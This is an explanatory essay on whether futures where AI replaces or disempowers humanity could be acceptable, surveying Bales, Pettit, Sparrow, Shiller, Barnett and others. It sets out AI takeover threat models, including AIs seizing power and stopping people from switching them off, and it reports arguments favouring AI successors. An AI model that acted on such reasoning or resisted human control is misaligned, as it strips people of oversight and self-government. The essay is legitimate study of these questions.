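# Would a future that humans do not control but sentient life survives be acceptable? The dispute and the role of coherent extrapolated volition

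## The possible outcomes and the questions they raise

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work. If they succeed, people may lose control of the future. Humans might live on in comfort under machines that make all the large decisions, or they might die out and leave behind artificial minds with friendships, arts and ambitions of their own. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such futures would be good, merely tolerable or catastrophic, partly because they have different futures in mind or are answering different questions about the same one.

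Disempowerment here means that humans lose the ability to decide the course of the future, whether or not they survive or live well. It is permanent if nothing can ever reverse it. A successor is a mind or civilisation, usually artificial, that takes control of the future from humanity. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and most philosophers regard any sentient being as a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. An aligned AI tries to do what the people it serves want, while an unaligned AI pursues other goals. What people want is hard to determine, and in 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should aim at coherent extrapolated volition (CEV): what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought better and had matured together.

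Some people already hope that AI will succeed humanity. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel, who attended, describes the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The audience included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. A researcher at a major AI company told her he would be content for no humans to survive, since AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should stay a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that. Samuel describes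 successionism, the view that it would be good or at least acceptable for AI successors to replace humanity, as highly influential. One invited audience is weak evidence of how many people hold this view, and she expects the average person to find it repugnant, but at least a few of the people who work on AI hold it.

### A grid of outcomes

The possible outcomes differ on four yes-or-no questions. Do humans survive? Do humans control the future? Does the future contain sentience? If so, is that sentience varied, with many kinds of minds living many kinds of lives?

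These give sixteen combinations, but most can be ruled out. Variety is only a question where there is sentience. If humans survive, sentience does too, and if they are extinct they control nothing, with one exception. In a footnote to *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales notes that people might draw up a plan that AI systems keep carrying out after the last human has died, in which case humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation. Without that exception, seven combinations remain, and the dispute mostly concerns the following outcomes.

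| Outcome | Humans survive | Humans control the future | Sentience | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Humans alive, comfortable and powerless | Yes | No | Yes | Either |
| Varied sentient minds in place of humans | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A universe run by a non-sentient optimiser | No | No | No | Not applicable |
| A universe of suffering | Either | Either | Yes | Either |

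A non-sentient optimiser is an AI that pursues some goal with enormous competence but feels nothing. The usual example is a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips. The table does not include a civilisation of endless copies of one contented mind, which would be sentient but lack variety.

The universe of suffering shows the main limit of the grid. The answer on sentience is yes whether minds feel agony or joy, so a galaxy of tormented minds can have the same four answers as a galaxy of happy ones. Human control does not rule out the tormented galaxy, since people have run cruel societies before.

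The outcomes also don't specify scale. Suppose humans keep the Solar System while a non-sentient optimiser takes every other star in the Milky Way, at least a hundred billion of them. This counts as the comfortable, powerless outcome because humans survive and there is sentience, yet almost all of the galaxy is as empty of experience as it would be under the optimiser alone. Anyone who cares about the whole cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach, needs to know how much of it each answer describes.

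Who counts as human is also open to dispute, and the philosopher Émile Torres objects to the word "successionism" on these grounds. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) says that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but still want "posthumans" to take over from the biological species, provided that these posthumans are transformed versions of people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Someone who thinks an upload is the same person will say that humans survive in that future, while Torres calls the same outlook pro-extinctionist. The grid cannot be used to settle this question, and the answer makes a large difference to which outcome a given enthusiast is defending.

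### What it means to lose control

"Control" can mean several things, and humans can have some of them without the others. Bales distinguishes "power over" from "power to". One person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. Power to is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. From this distinction, Bales derives three forms of human disempowerment.

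- **Domination:** AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans. The illegitimacy is essential. A basketball coach who decides on training and positions, with the team's consent and for the players' good, has power over them without disempowering them. On some accounts domination needs no actual interference: the ability to interfere is enough.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, because they can no longer get food and shelter, form social connections or find meaning in what they do.
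- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Democracy is not the test here. If one human dictator ran the world on a whim, humans would still be deciding its course.

Disempowerment, as defined earlier, is what Bales calls disenfranchisement, and the grid's question about control is meant to track it. Comfortable, powerless humans are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. They have houses, friends and absorbing hobbies, but no say in where civilisation goes. Whether they also live under domination depends on what makes power legitimate. If legitimacy only requires the AI to use its power for their benefit, they do not, but if it also requires the AI to answer to them in some way, they probably do, however kind the AI is.

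Bales briefly mentions a harder case, in which an AI shapes what people believe and want, and civilisation then develops as they wish. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. On the grid, this case would count as human control, but that control would mean very little because the AI would have shaped people's wishes.

Bales shows that AI systems could gain power without humans losing it, because of his two notions of power, only power over someone requires that someone else lose power. The usual reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal. Those are forms of power to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients who recover can do more as well.

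So the argument needs further steps, and Bales supplies several. AI systems might control people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching the systems off or building rivals. They might also take resources that people need. How far they would go depends on the scope of their goals. A system whose goal is to give advice on one stock trade within the next minute has little reason to run civilisation, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, might have much more. Bales also says that an AI has reason to seek power over people only if it is in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to get that power but weak enough that human labour is still useful and human resistance still dangerous. Even then, trade might serve it better than force, as it often does between nations.

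Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to be extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. But the Goldilocks argument is less reassuring about disenfranchisement than about domination, because an AI that neither needs nor fears people has no reason to dominate them but may still transform the world without consulting them. Bales concedes that change on that scale would bring its own risks, and that such an AI would have one less reason to avoid harming people.

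### Three routes to disempowerment

Bales examines the takeover route, in which AI systems actively seize power. In this scenario, AI systems become more numerous than people and more capable in many domains, and they come to operate inside armies and economies. Some of them pursue goals, and power helps with most goals. Nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that those goals include respect for human flourishing. So the systems take what they need, perhaps by coordinating with one another. Experts disagree sharply about how seriously to take this. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on AI, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take the threat seriously, while Yann LeCun has dismissed the idea of an existential threat from AI as preposterous.

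*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control without any seizure of power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to make and pass on ideas. As AI takes over these roles, that need disappears, and with it much of the pressure to keep people content. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it, since a firm that keeps its human staff may lose out to one that does not. Losing influence in one area can also weaken it in others. Wealth from automated firms can buy political influence, and a government that no longer depends on taxing wages has less reason to listen when citizens object. States that live on oil revenue rather than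 taxes are a partial precedent.

This argument does not require any AI to be unaligned, because humanity as a whole could lose control even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Its weak point is the assumption that people will not coordinate in time. Voters and legislators would keep real power through the early stages and could use it to protect their position, if they noticed what was happening and agreed on a response before losing that power.

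The remaining route is deliberate handover, in which people choose to let AI systems take charge. By late 2026 critics were calling this "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who said the only outcome he could foresee after superintelligence arrives was permanent human disempowerment, hopefully under a benevolent AI. He told her that he didn't prefer this outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees held a more positive version of the view, having come to agree that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic disputes its report.

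People who reject handover are easier to find than people with a worked-out alternative. The AI researcher Jan Leike has disowned handover, and Boaz Barak, another AI researcher, wants humans to stay in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent for its type but takes it as proof that there is no real plan, because the proposal would require a cap on the rate of AI progress and Barak does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz knows of only one option that is neither a handover nor at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

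### Four questions about any outcome

People who argue about these futures often conflate four questions: whether the outcome is good, whether it is better than extinction, whether it is good enough to accept, and whether anyone may choose it for everyone else.

Whether an outcome is good depends on a theory of value, and two theories come up throughout the dispute. Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of wellbeing in them, regardless of whose it is or whether those beings would have existed anyway. They would therefore prefer a vast population of happy successors to a small population of happy humans, and would see no value in a universe of paperclips. On the person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and nobody is worse off for never having existed. Humans killed in a takeover lose a great deal on this view, and the happiness of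 successors who would otherwise never have lived does not make up for that loss.

Being better than extinction is a much lower bar. The AI company employee in Teslo's account thought disempowerment was better than death, but did not claim it was good. Suppose, for illustration, that human extinction with nothing afterwards scores 0, comfortable powerlessness scores 40, and a flourishing future under human control scores 100. Powerlessness is then far better than extinction but still forfeits most of what was possible. Both count as disasters under Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Bales quotes, because it covers extinction and any event that permanently and drastically destroys the potential for desirable development. A universe of suffering would score below 0, making it worse than extinction.

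Whether 40 is good enough to accept depends on what happens if people refuse it. If holding out for human control has a 30 per cent chance of success and ends in extinction otherwise, holding out is worth 30 in expectation, and a person who goes by expected value should take the 40. At a 50 per cent chance, that person should refuse. Two people can therefore agree on how good the outcome is but disagree about accepting it, because they estimate differently a probability that neither can measure. The employee, who was himself helping to build superintelligence, also assumed that nobody can now stop it. If that is true, there may be little left to accept or refuse.

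A high score also does not settle the separate question of the right to choose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an argument of this kind in response to the Axios report. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post, which compares government by AI to autocracy. Defenders of autocracy have always said that it makes better and faster decisions. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and that the same applies to rule by AI.

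The standard also applies to the companies themselves, although he does not take it that far. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that nobody voted to build machines that could replace people, and that a legitimate process would have begun by asking whether to build them at all. Amodei could reply that no democracy votes on every invention in advance. That reply works for most inventions, because voters can restrict or ban them later, but not for any AI that would leave voters permanently unable to reverse the decision.

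## What people lose if they survive without control

The AI company employee who hoped for a benevolent AI imagined a future in which people live well but make no important decisions. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as the likely result if companies stay on their present course and soon build AI that can advance technology without human help.

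Farm animals suffer because people get something valuable out of them, and wild species die out because saving them is costly or because nobody notices in time. The author argues that neither cause would apply to a mature superintelligence, which would have no use for human labour and could keep humanity in comfort with a negligible part of the matter and energy within its reach. Even a faint preference for human survival would then be enough, much as people might spare a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if they could do so safely while giving up almost nothing. AI systems might pick up such a preference from the human writing in their training data, or from attempts at alignment that only partly work.

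AIs that cared only faintly about humans would also leave them very little. According to the post, the reachable universe contains about 4 billion galaxies, and humanity would get a "tiny little bit" of it. People could live long, healthy lives and pursue their own projects, but none could grow into a mind as powerful as the AIs in charge, because they would not have enough matter.

In the comments, the author gives rough odds of 2 per cent that humanity gets a significant part of the cosmic endowment, 20 per cent that it goes extinct, and 1 per cent that something warps human life against people's considered wishes. That leaves about 77 per cent for comfortable disempowerment. On these odds, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and a 98 per cent chance of losing nearly all of its potential future. These are one person's guesses, but they show how two people could agree on a forecast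 while one calls it good news and the other calls it bad.

Whether comfortable disempowerment counts as doom depends on what people would lose. They might lose security, self-government, a share of the resources or the power to correct mistakes, but not necessarily all of these.

### Security

People in this future would live well only for as long as the AIs wanted them to. One commenter calls the arrangement fragile. If the AIs valued humans slightly less than other uses of the same resources, humans would die out, and if the AIs valued humans slightly more, they would share power with them. This outcome is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because keeping humans would take so few resources that even a very weak preference would be enough. But the author concedes that the AIs must still have some preference for keeping humans.

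Another commenter borrows an analogy from Yudkowsky. If an AI surrounded the Sun with energy collectors, it would give up about the same share of its wealth by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight as a billionaire would by giving away a couple of dollars, and billionaires do not hand everyone a couple of dollars. The author replies that billionaires face more requests than they can meet, while humanity would be one conspicuous cause. People spend a little on endangered species, and a similar effort by AIs would be enough to keep humans alive, but people have also let many species die out.

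The goodwill would also have to take effect early, because an AI in a hurry might strip the Earth for materials before it had anywhere else to build. The author answers that even an AI willing to spare little for humans could rebuild humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Everyone now alive would still die, even though what the post calls "the future of humanity" would be preserved, so a prediction that humanity will survive doesn't necessarily mean that people alive today will.

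*Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that states run by AI could come to treat people as threats or inconveniences to manage. If Bales's Goldilocks argument is right, that danger would be greatest during the transition, while people can still interfere.

Better engineering could in principle remove this worry. If someone proved that the AIs would stay kind forever, would people still have anything to complain about?

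### Self-government

Philip Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* gives a reason to think they would. Pettit defends freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. His account improves on two weaker ones. For Thomas Hobbes, a choice is free if nothing blocks the option you prefer. Isaiah Berlin saw that, on this account, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison, so he required every option to be open, like a row of doors, including the ones you don't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could stop you whenever he liked, because even if he lets you through every door, you go where you please only with his permission.

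Pettit says that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree. Prospect's *Just freedom* gives his example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband denies her nothing but has tremendous power over her. Humans under a benevolent AI would be in Nora's position. If the AI never interfered, Hobbes and Berlin would have to call them free, but Pettit would not.

States can also restrict people's options, but Pettit doesn't think that all government is domination. On his view, a state avoids dominating its citizens if they share control over it equally, through elections, courts, a free press, protest and limits on what officials may do. People who dislike a law can then put it down to tough luck, without suspecting a hostile or indifferent will behind it. Bales's definition of domination left open what makes power legitimate, and Pettit's answer is equally shared control, which a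 ruler's kindness cannot replace.

Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. He begins with a 1970 remark about computers in control by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow objects to people being pets at all, however well they are treated. An AI might consult people and explain its decisions, but people who remained unconvinced could not overthrow it, and he regards overthrow as the ultimate check on any government. He expects people to pander to the AI, as dogs do to their owners. A machine designed so that it could never want to act against human interests might leave people free, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could build one, or that it would count as a genuine agent.

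One possible reply, from the LessWrong post, is that a superintelligence could shape the world much as the laws of physics do, which fix every detail of what happens without coercing anyone, and still leave people's decisions their own. On Pettit's account, the comparison fails because physics has no will. Natural limits can take away a person's capacity to act, but only another agent can dominate that person. An AI that could change its rules would be such an agent, and Sparrow doubts that anyone can build one that could not change them.

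In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) objects that Sparrow's reasoning would also condemn a perfectly good God, whom nobody could overthrow or meet as an equal. Anyone who would be glad for such a God to exist must think that some domination is acceptable. Luck then imagines a humanity so corrupted by luxury that it sets out to destroy alien civilisations. An AI would stop this only if it were able to act against human interests. Luck thinks it would be better if the AI could, and concludes that people should want optimal freedom, which allows a ruler who interferes only when that is right.

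Luck's example shows that other values can outweigh non-domination, which Pettit need not deny, since he accepts that freedom is not the only value. The example supports only a power to prevent atrocities, which is much narrower than running everything. It does not follow that humans should welcome rule by AI, and Luck does not conclude that they should, because he is not confident that a real AI would be the right kind of ruler. His other example is parents, who rightly have power over their children, but unlike permanent disempowerment, that power ends when the children grow up.

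In *Considerations on Representative Government*, John Stuart Mill worries about what a good despot would do to people's characters. He grants, for argument's sake, a ruler who sees everything and governs well. One man of superhuman mental activity would then manage a passive people. Few of them would think hard about questions they could not affect, or care about a country for which they could do nothing, and they would turn to private comforts and amusements. Mill offers little evidence beyond Rome, and many people today have full lives while taking almost no part in politics. The loss of control would probably harm a would-be reformer much more than someone absorbed in family or music.

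*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) goes further and describes hypothetical "happy slaves" who let an AI choose their dinner, job, partner and vote. Their condition is closer to what Bales calls incapacitation than to disenfranchisement. A considerate AI might refuse to run people's lives.

A simpler case separates the value of control from its effects. Suppose life feels exactly the same in two towns, but the council's decisions take effect in the first because the residents have the authority to make them, and in the second because an AI happens to agree every time. Anyone who thinks the first town is better off values control for its own sake, while anyone who sees no difference should care about self-government only for what it does for security, character and the correction of mistakes.

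### The share of resources

How much people lose by getting only a small share of the cosmic endowment depends on how value grows with resources. If there are 4 billion reachable galaxies of similar size and humans keep one millionth of them, they would have 4,000 galaxies, which may be more than a "tiny little bit" suggests.

A total utilitarian might think value is linear in resources, because twice the resources could support twice as many happy lives. On that view, humanity keeps 0.0001 per cent of the possible value and loses the rest. If value instead grows with the base-10 logarithm of resources, every tenfold increase adds the same amount. The whole endowment of 10^20 units is then worth 20 and the human share of 10^14 units is worth 14, so humanity keeps 70 per cent of the possible value.

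In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much of its potential a surviving civilisation is likely to achieve. By their definition, the best future is more than twice as good as a lesser one if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than the lesser one for certain. Gambles at other odds define other ratios in the same way. If extinction is worth 0, the two views give very different answers about when to risk a future that achieves a small share of the potential for a chance at the best one.

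| How value grows | Whole endowment | Human share | Value kept | Chance of the whole needed to justify the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 10^20 | 10^14 | 0.0001% | More than 1 in a million |
| With the base-10 logarithm | 20 | 14 | 70% | More than 70% |

The 70 per cent figure is less robust than it looks, because it depends on the size of the unit. On the logarithmic view, one unit of resources has zero value. If the unit were a million times larger, the endowment would be 10^14 units and the human share 10^8, so humanity would keep 8/14 of the value, or 57 per cent. The linear figure would not change. Both calculations also assume that whatever the AIs do with their share is worthless to us, which is disputed.

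Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome?* calls moral views "easygoing" if they count many futures as close to the best one, and "fussy" if they count few. People's own wishes differ similarly. Someone who wants a long healthy life, good company and interesting work could have all of it with far less than a galaxy, and another million galaxies would add almost nothing. Someone who wants the universe to contain as many flourishing lives as possible would consider a future with only that small share an almost total loss. So would someone who hopes to become a mind equal to the strongest AIs, since that would take more than a small share. Even modest wishes can require a lot of resources if they include living for as long as physics permits, because resources will eventually run out and a small stock supports fewer or shorter lives.

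This also affects how long people would be willing to wait before building superintelligence. In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the author estimates that the expansion of the universe puts one more galaxy out of reach every few years. A delay of 1,000 years would therefore lose a few hundred galaxies out of 4 billion, or roughly 0.00001 per cent. A person with cosmic ambitions would give up very little by waiting for a better chance at the rest, but a person who mainly wants AI to cure their own diseases would die long before the wait ended.

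### The power to correct mistakes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) attributes the existential danger of disempowerment to its permanence, not to AI doing jobs that people used to do. If people can take a job back, they can undo the mistake of handing it over.

Democracies already hand some decisions to bodies that voters do not elect. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives the example of independent central banks, which work partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. A legal right to override a superintelligence would do little if people could not use it in practice. The usual remedies for an unaccountable institution, such as replacing its officials or narrowing its mandate, would not help either, because the problem would be the gap in ability between people and the superintelligence. People might not even understand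 the rules well enough to object. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AIs drafting and interpreting laws might write them to suit machines, making them harder for people to understand.

Mill thought that a despot who allowed free discussion would eventually face a hostile majority and have to give way to it or be replaced by someone who would. But a human despot needs subjects to work, fight and obey. An AI that needs none of this could let people complain forever without giving way.

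An AI in control could also plausibly be much better than any parliament at noticing its own mistakes of fact, such as a wrong harvest forecast. Mistakes about what is good for people are harder to notice, because an AI with slightly wrong goals would not see anything to correct. For example, an AI that cared about human welfare but gave too much weight to safety might forbid mountaineering, dangerous research and eventually most kinds of adventure. People might hate this, and the AI could understand their objections perfectly without sharing them.

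Making people more secure could make this problem worse. The best protection against an AI that turns cruel is to make its motives permanent, but Sparrow points out that this raises the risk that its fixed idea of human interests will diverge from people's own. The LessWrong post likewise predicts that competent AIs will keep their values from drifting, so that their slight goodwill lasts indefinitely. Any error in that goodwill would then also last indefinitely.

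Even rare errors become likely over a long future. Suppose that in each century a ruler has a 1 per cent chance of making a serious error about what people need. Over 10,000 years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A society might suffer from such an error for a generation or two if it could correct itself, but would otherwise be stuck with it. Humans in control might well make more errors than an AI would, and some of those, such as a war that kills everyone, cannot be corrected either. The power to correct mistakes is valuable only to people who live long enough to use it. That value is additional to option value, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

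### What happened to the aristocrats

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) disputes the view that humans will stay in charge of an AI economy because they will own its capital. It draws a parallel with the Industrial Revolution, when landowning aristocrats started with most of the capital and control of politics but became minor players at best within 100 to 200 years. Wealth now came from factories and railways, and much of the growth went to new firms that were hard for outsiders to identify and invest in. Humans who own today's companies might similarly fail to gain a stake in the new companies that drive growth in an AI economy.

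Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, accepted this forecast in a comment on the post but denied that the outcome need be bad. He compared humans to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who could perhaps have held back industry and kept their rank for several more decades. But many of them gained as individuals from industrial growth. Some became industrialists, and in time they came to care more about other people's welfare than about the dominance of their class. In Barnett's view, humans could similarly prosper as AI grows, and even upload themselves and join the AIs. The comparison is part of his wider case for accepting AI successors.

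The comparison with aristocrats works best for resources. If a class's share falls from half of an economy of 100 to a twentieth of an economy of 10,000, its wealth still grows from 50 to 500. The comparison is weaker for the other losses, because the aristocrats had advantages that disempowered humans might lack.

Many aristocrats kept their legal rights. Where they became ordinary citizens of a democracy, they also kept a vote, so in Pettit's terms they went from masters to equals, whereas humans under AI rule would become wards. The history is also harsher than Barnett's version. One commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* lists the French royals and the Qing dynasty among those who lost out, while another says that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. A third asks for figures on what became of typical aristocrats, which the comparison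 needs. Someone else doubts that powerful AIs would respect human property at all, since the present system gives AIs no property rights.

Aristocrats also belonged to the same species as the industrialists who displaced them. They could marry into industrial families, and both groups needed breathable air. AIs would not share such physical needs, and the commenter who asks "how's veganism doing?" has a point about how badly humans treat species that cannot fight back.

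An aristocrat who lost his fortune could still get a job. Barnett (2025) himself raises the possibility, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, that AI will take away this fallback. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour's share of income will probably approach zero, but takes no position on whether absolute wages will rise. Elsewhere, Barnett compares humans in an AI economy to retired people who live on their property and government welfare. Retirement can be very comfortable, but today's pensioners can vote, and the state that pays them still needs their children's work. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that once states no longer need people's work, existing imbalances of power may become permanent, even if everyone is materially comfortable.

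One commenter thinks the parallel would fail if alignment worked well. Humans would then resemble aristocrats whose workers and factory managers were all devoted to enriching them, and would probably keep most of their capital.

Another commenter objects to Barnett's suggestion that people should widen their sympathies to include AIs, calling it "advance capitulation to whoever takes over". If people may change their values to suit the winner, they could learn to welcome any outcome. This resembles Berlin's objection about the prisoner who learns to like prison. Barnett could reply that some changes in values are improvements. The aristocrats who came to care about peasants were recognizing that the peasants' lives had always mattered, not just adapting to defeat, though the comparison holds only if the AIs' lives would matter too.

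## The case that sentient successors make a future good

If AIs' lives matter, a future in which humans lose control contains gains as well as losses, and the gains might be much larger. Several writers argue that such a future could be as good as one humans control, or better.

1. What makes a future good is the welfare, or the satisfied preferences, of the moral patients who live in it.
2. A mind's species and substrate, the material it runs on, do not matter in themselves.
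3. AI successors could be moral patients, and there could be vast numbers of them.
4. So a future that they control could be as good as one that humans control, or better.

The first two premises are claims about value, and theories of value differ over them.

| View | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | What AIs need in order to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism about feelings | Accepts | Accepts | Sentience |
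| Total utilitarianism about preferences | Accepts | Accepts | Preferences, perhaps without sentience |
| Person-affecting view | Accepts in part, but sees no gain in creating happy minds | Accepts | Welfare of their own |
| Valuing the human species for its own sake | Rejects | Rejects | Nothing would make them an adequate replacement |

The third premise also depends on a theory of mind. Functionalists think a mental state is defined by what it does, so they think a computer that worked in the right way would have feelings. People who think consciousness requires living tissue reject the premise. In one survey, effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, were asked whether most of the expected value in the future comes from digital or other non-biological minds. Overall, 22 per cent agreed and 47 per cent disagreed. Among those who ranked AI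 risk as a top priority, 37 per cent agreed and 30 per cent disagreed.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a future under AI control could be good. The successors might feel nothing, or they might suffer. To judge the AIs that companies are likely to build, we also need to know how probable good outcomes are.

### From mind children to worthy successors

The idea predates modern AI. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), the philosopher Alexandre Erler traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) and a 1994 article by Marvin Minsky. Moravec and Minsky both suggested that replacing humans with artificial successors could be desirable under the right conditions. Moravec's title compares AIs to offspring, as later writers often do.

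The philosopher Derek Shiller's 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* gives a careful version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. It is wrong to take a small benefit for ourselves at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice changes who will exist.
2. Benefits to future generations are not relevantly different from harms. So if we can greatly improve their wellbeing at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should.
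3. Human lives fall well short of the best possible lives, and we will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better and use resources more efficiently.
4. Land, energy and materials are finite, so whatever we spend on human lives is unavailable for those better lives.
5. So we should bring the human race to an end and devote the resources to artificial successors.

The phrase about who will exist refers to a well-known puzzle. A policy that warms the planet also changes which couples meet and when they have children. People born under that policy would otherwise never have existed, so if their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off. Most people still think it would be wrong to adopt the policy for a modest economic gain.

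Shiller uses this puzzle to defend the second step against the objection that we must not lower people's wellbeing but need not raise it. If our choice determines who exists, we are choosing between a population with more wellbeing and one with less, not changing the wellbeing of any particular person. A duty not to choose the worse population is then hard to separate from a duty to choose the better one. He adds that almost every large policy helps some future people and harms others, so if only harms counted, we could hardly adopt any policy.

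Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways to replace humanity. He imagines each generation having fewer children than the last, though people would keep the right to have children, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He claims that replacement would be the good and decent thing for the species to do, but not that it is a duty.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that creating such offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths. This might help meet Shiller's condition that we sacrifice little, but it doesn't give us a reason to stop having human children.

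The argument depends mostly on its third step. Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, and that they can easily leave out cruelty, bias and ageing. He says that he cannot defend the assumption about consciousness in the paper. Even if he is right about what engineers will eventually be able to do, his argument does not support successors whose traits nobody chose.

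The fourth step depends on scarcity. On a crowded Earth, humans and successors might compete for land and energy. In a universe with billions of reachable galaxies, humans could keep the Solar System and leave almost everything else to the successors. The argument would then support sharing, unless even the tiny amount humans kept mattered.

Faggella, who organised the Worthy Successor symposium, also thinks the successor's traits matter. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Koetsier introduces him as the founder of Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, who has interviewed nearly 1,000 AI leaders. Faggella wants a successor more intelligent and capable than humans, but he also requires it to be conscious and to have what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing and generate new kinds of experience. By this standard, an AI that took over the world but felt nothing would be unworthy,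 however intelligent it was.

One commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues that rejecting every version of successionism, as some critics want to, is harder than it looks. If humans deserve the future simply because they hold power now, AIs that became more powerful would deserve it by the same rule. If humans deserve it because of some valuable quality, another kind of being might have more of that quality. The commenter agrees that many versions of successionism are obviously bad and that people should think hard before doing anything irreversible. The argument leaves out the possibility that people owe something to humanity because it is theirs, as parents do to their own children.

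### The AIs that nobody designed to be worthy

Barnett's case is bolder than Shiller's because it covers unaligned AIs. He argues that a total utilitarian has no strong reason to expect less value from these AIs than from aligned ones.

An AI could want paperclips and still be conscious, and it might get real satisfaction from making them. Many people, he thinks, miss this when they imagine an unaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser and conclude that its future would be worthless. We think it is good for a person who wants a luxury watch to be satisfied, though that desire is not obviously nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip. A civilisation of happy paperclip makers would be strange, but a total utilitarian could not call it worthless.

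Barnett also doubts that real AIs would have such odd goals. Their early training is mostly on human writing, so he expects their preferences to draw on human ideas of what is worth having, even if they don't match human preferences exactly. Others, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, are less sure. Christiano has compared unaligned AIs to automated corporations that spread through the universe maximising profit.

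Barnett's main evidence that AIs would be conscious comes from animals. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, but their last common ancestor with humans was a very simple creature that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both lines, it is probably not a rare accident. Barnett adds that most theories of consciousness explain it by how a mind processes information, and that a sophisticated AI could process information in the same way. This is some evidence, but humans and octopuses are both animals with nerve cells and bodies to protect, so they are better evidence about evolution than about computers.

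Aligned AIs might still do better if they were more likely to create happy minds on purpose, since some humans want that. Barnett considers this the more plausible objection but finds it weak. Few people are total utilitarians, and when people create conscious beings on a large scale, they do so mostly for meat. Most people would rather keep wild land natural than cover it with data centres full of happy AIs. They also tend to prefer small, rich populations, while a total utilitarian might prefer enormous ones with lower incomes. Unaligned AIs might lack some of these preferences and so unintentionally produce more of what a utilitarian wants.

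He concludes, with great uncertainty, that alignment is roughly neutral for a total utilitarian. In the comments, he puts the chance that alignment work makes things worse by utilitarian standards at more than 30 per cent, and perhaps more than 40. He still supports the work because AIs that share human preferences would be much better for the people alive now.

### What the critics say about unaligned AIs

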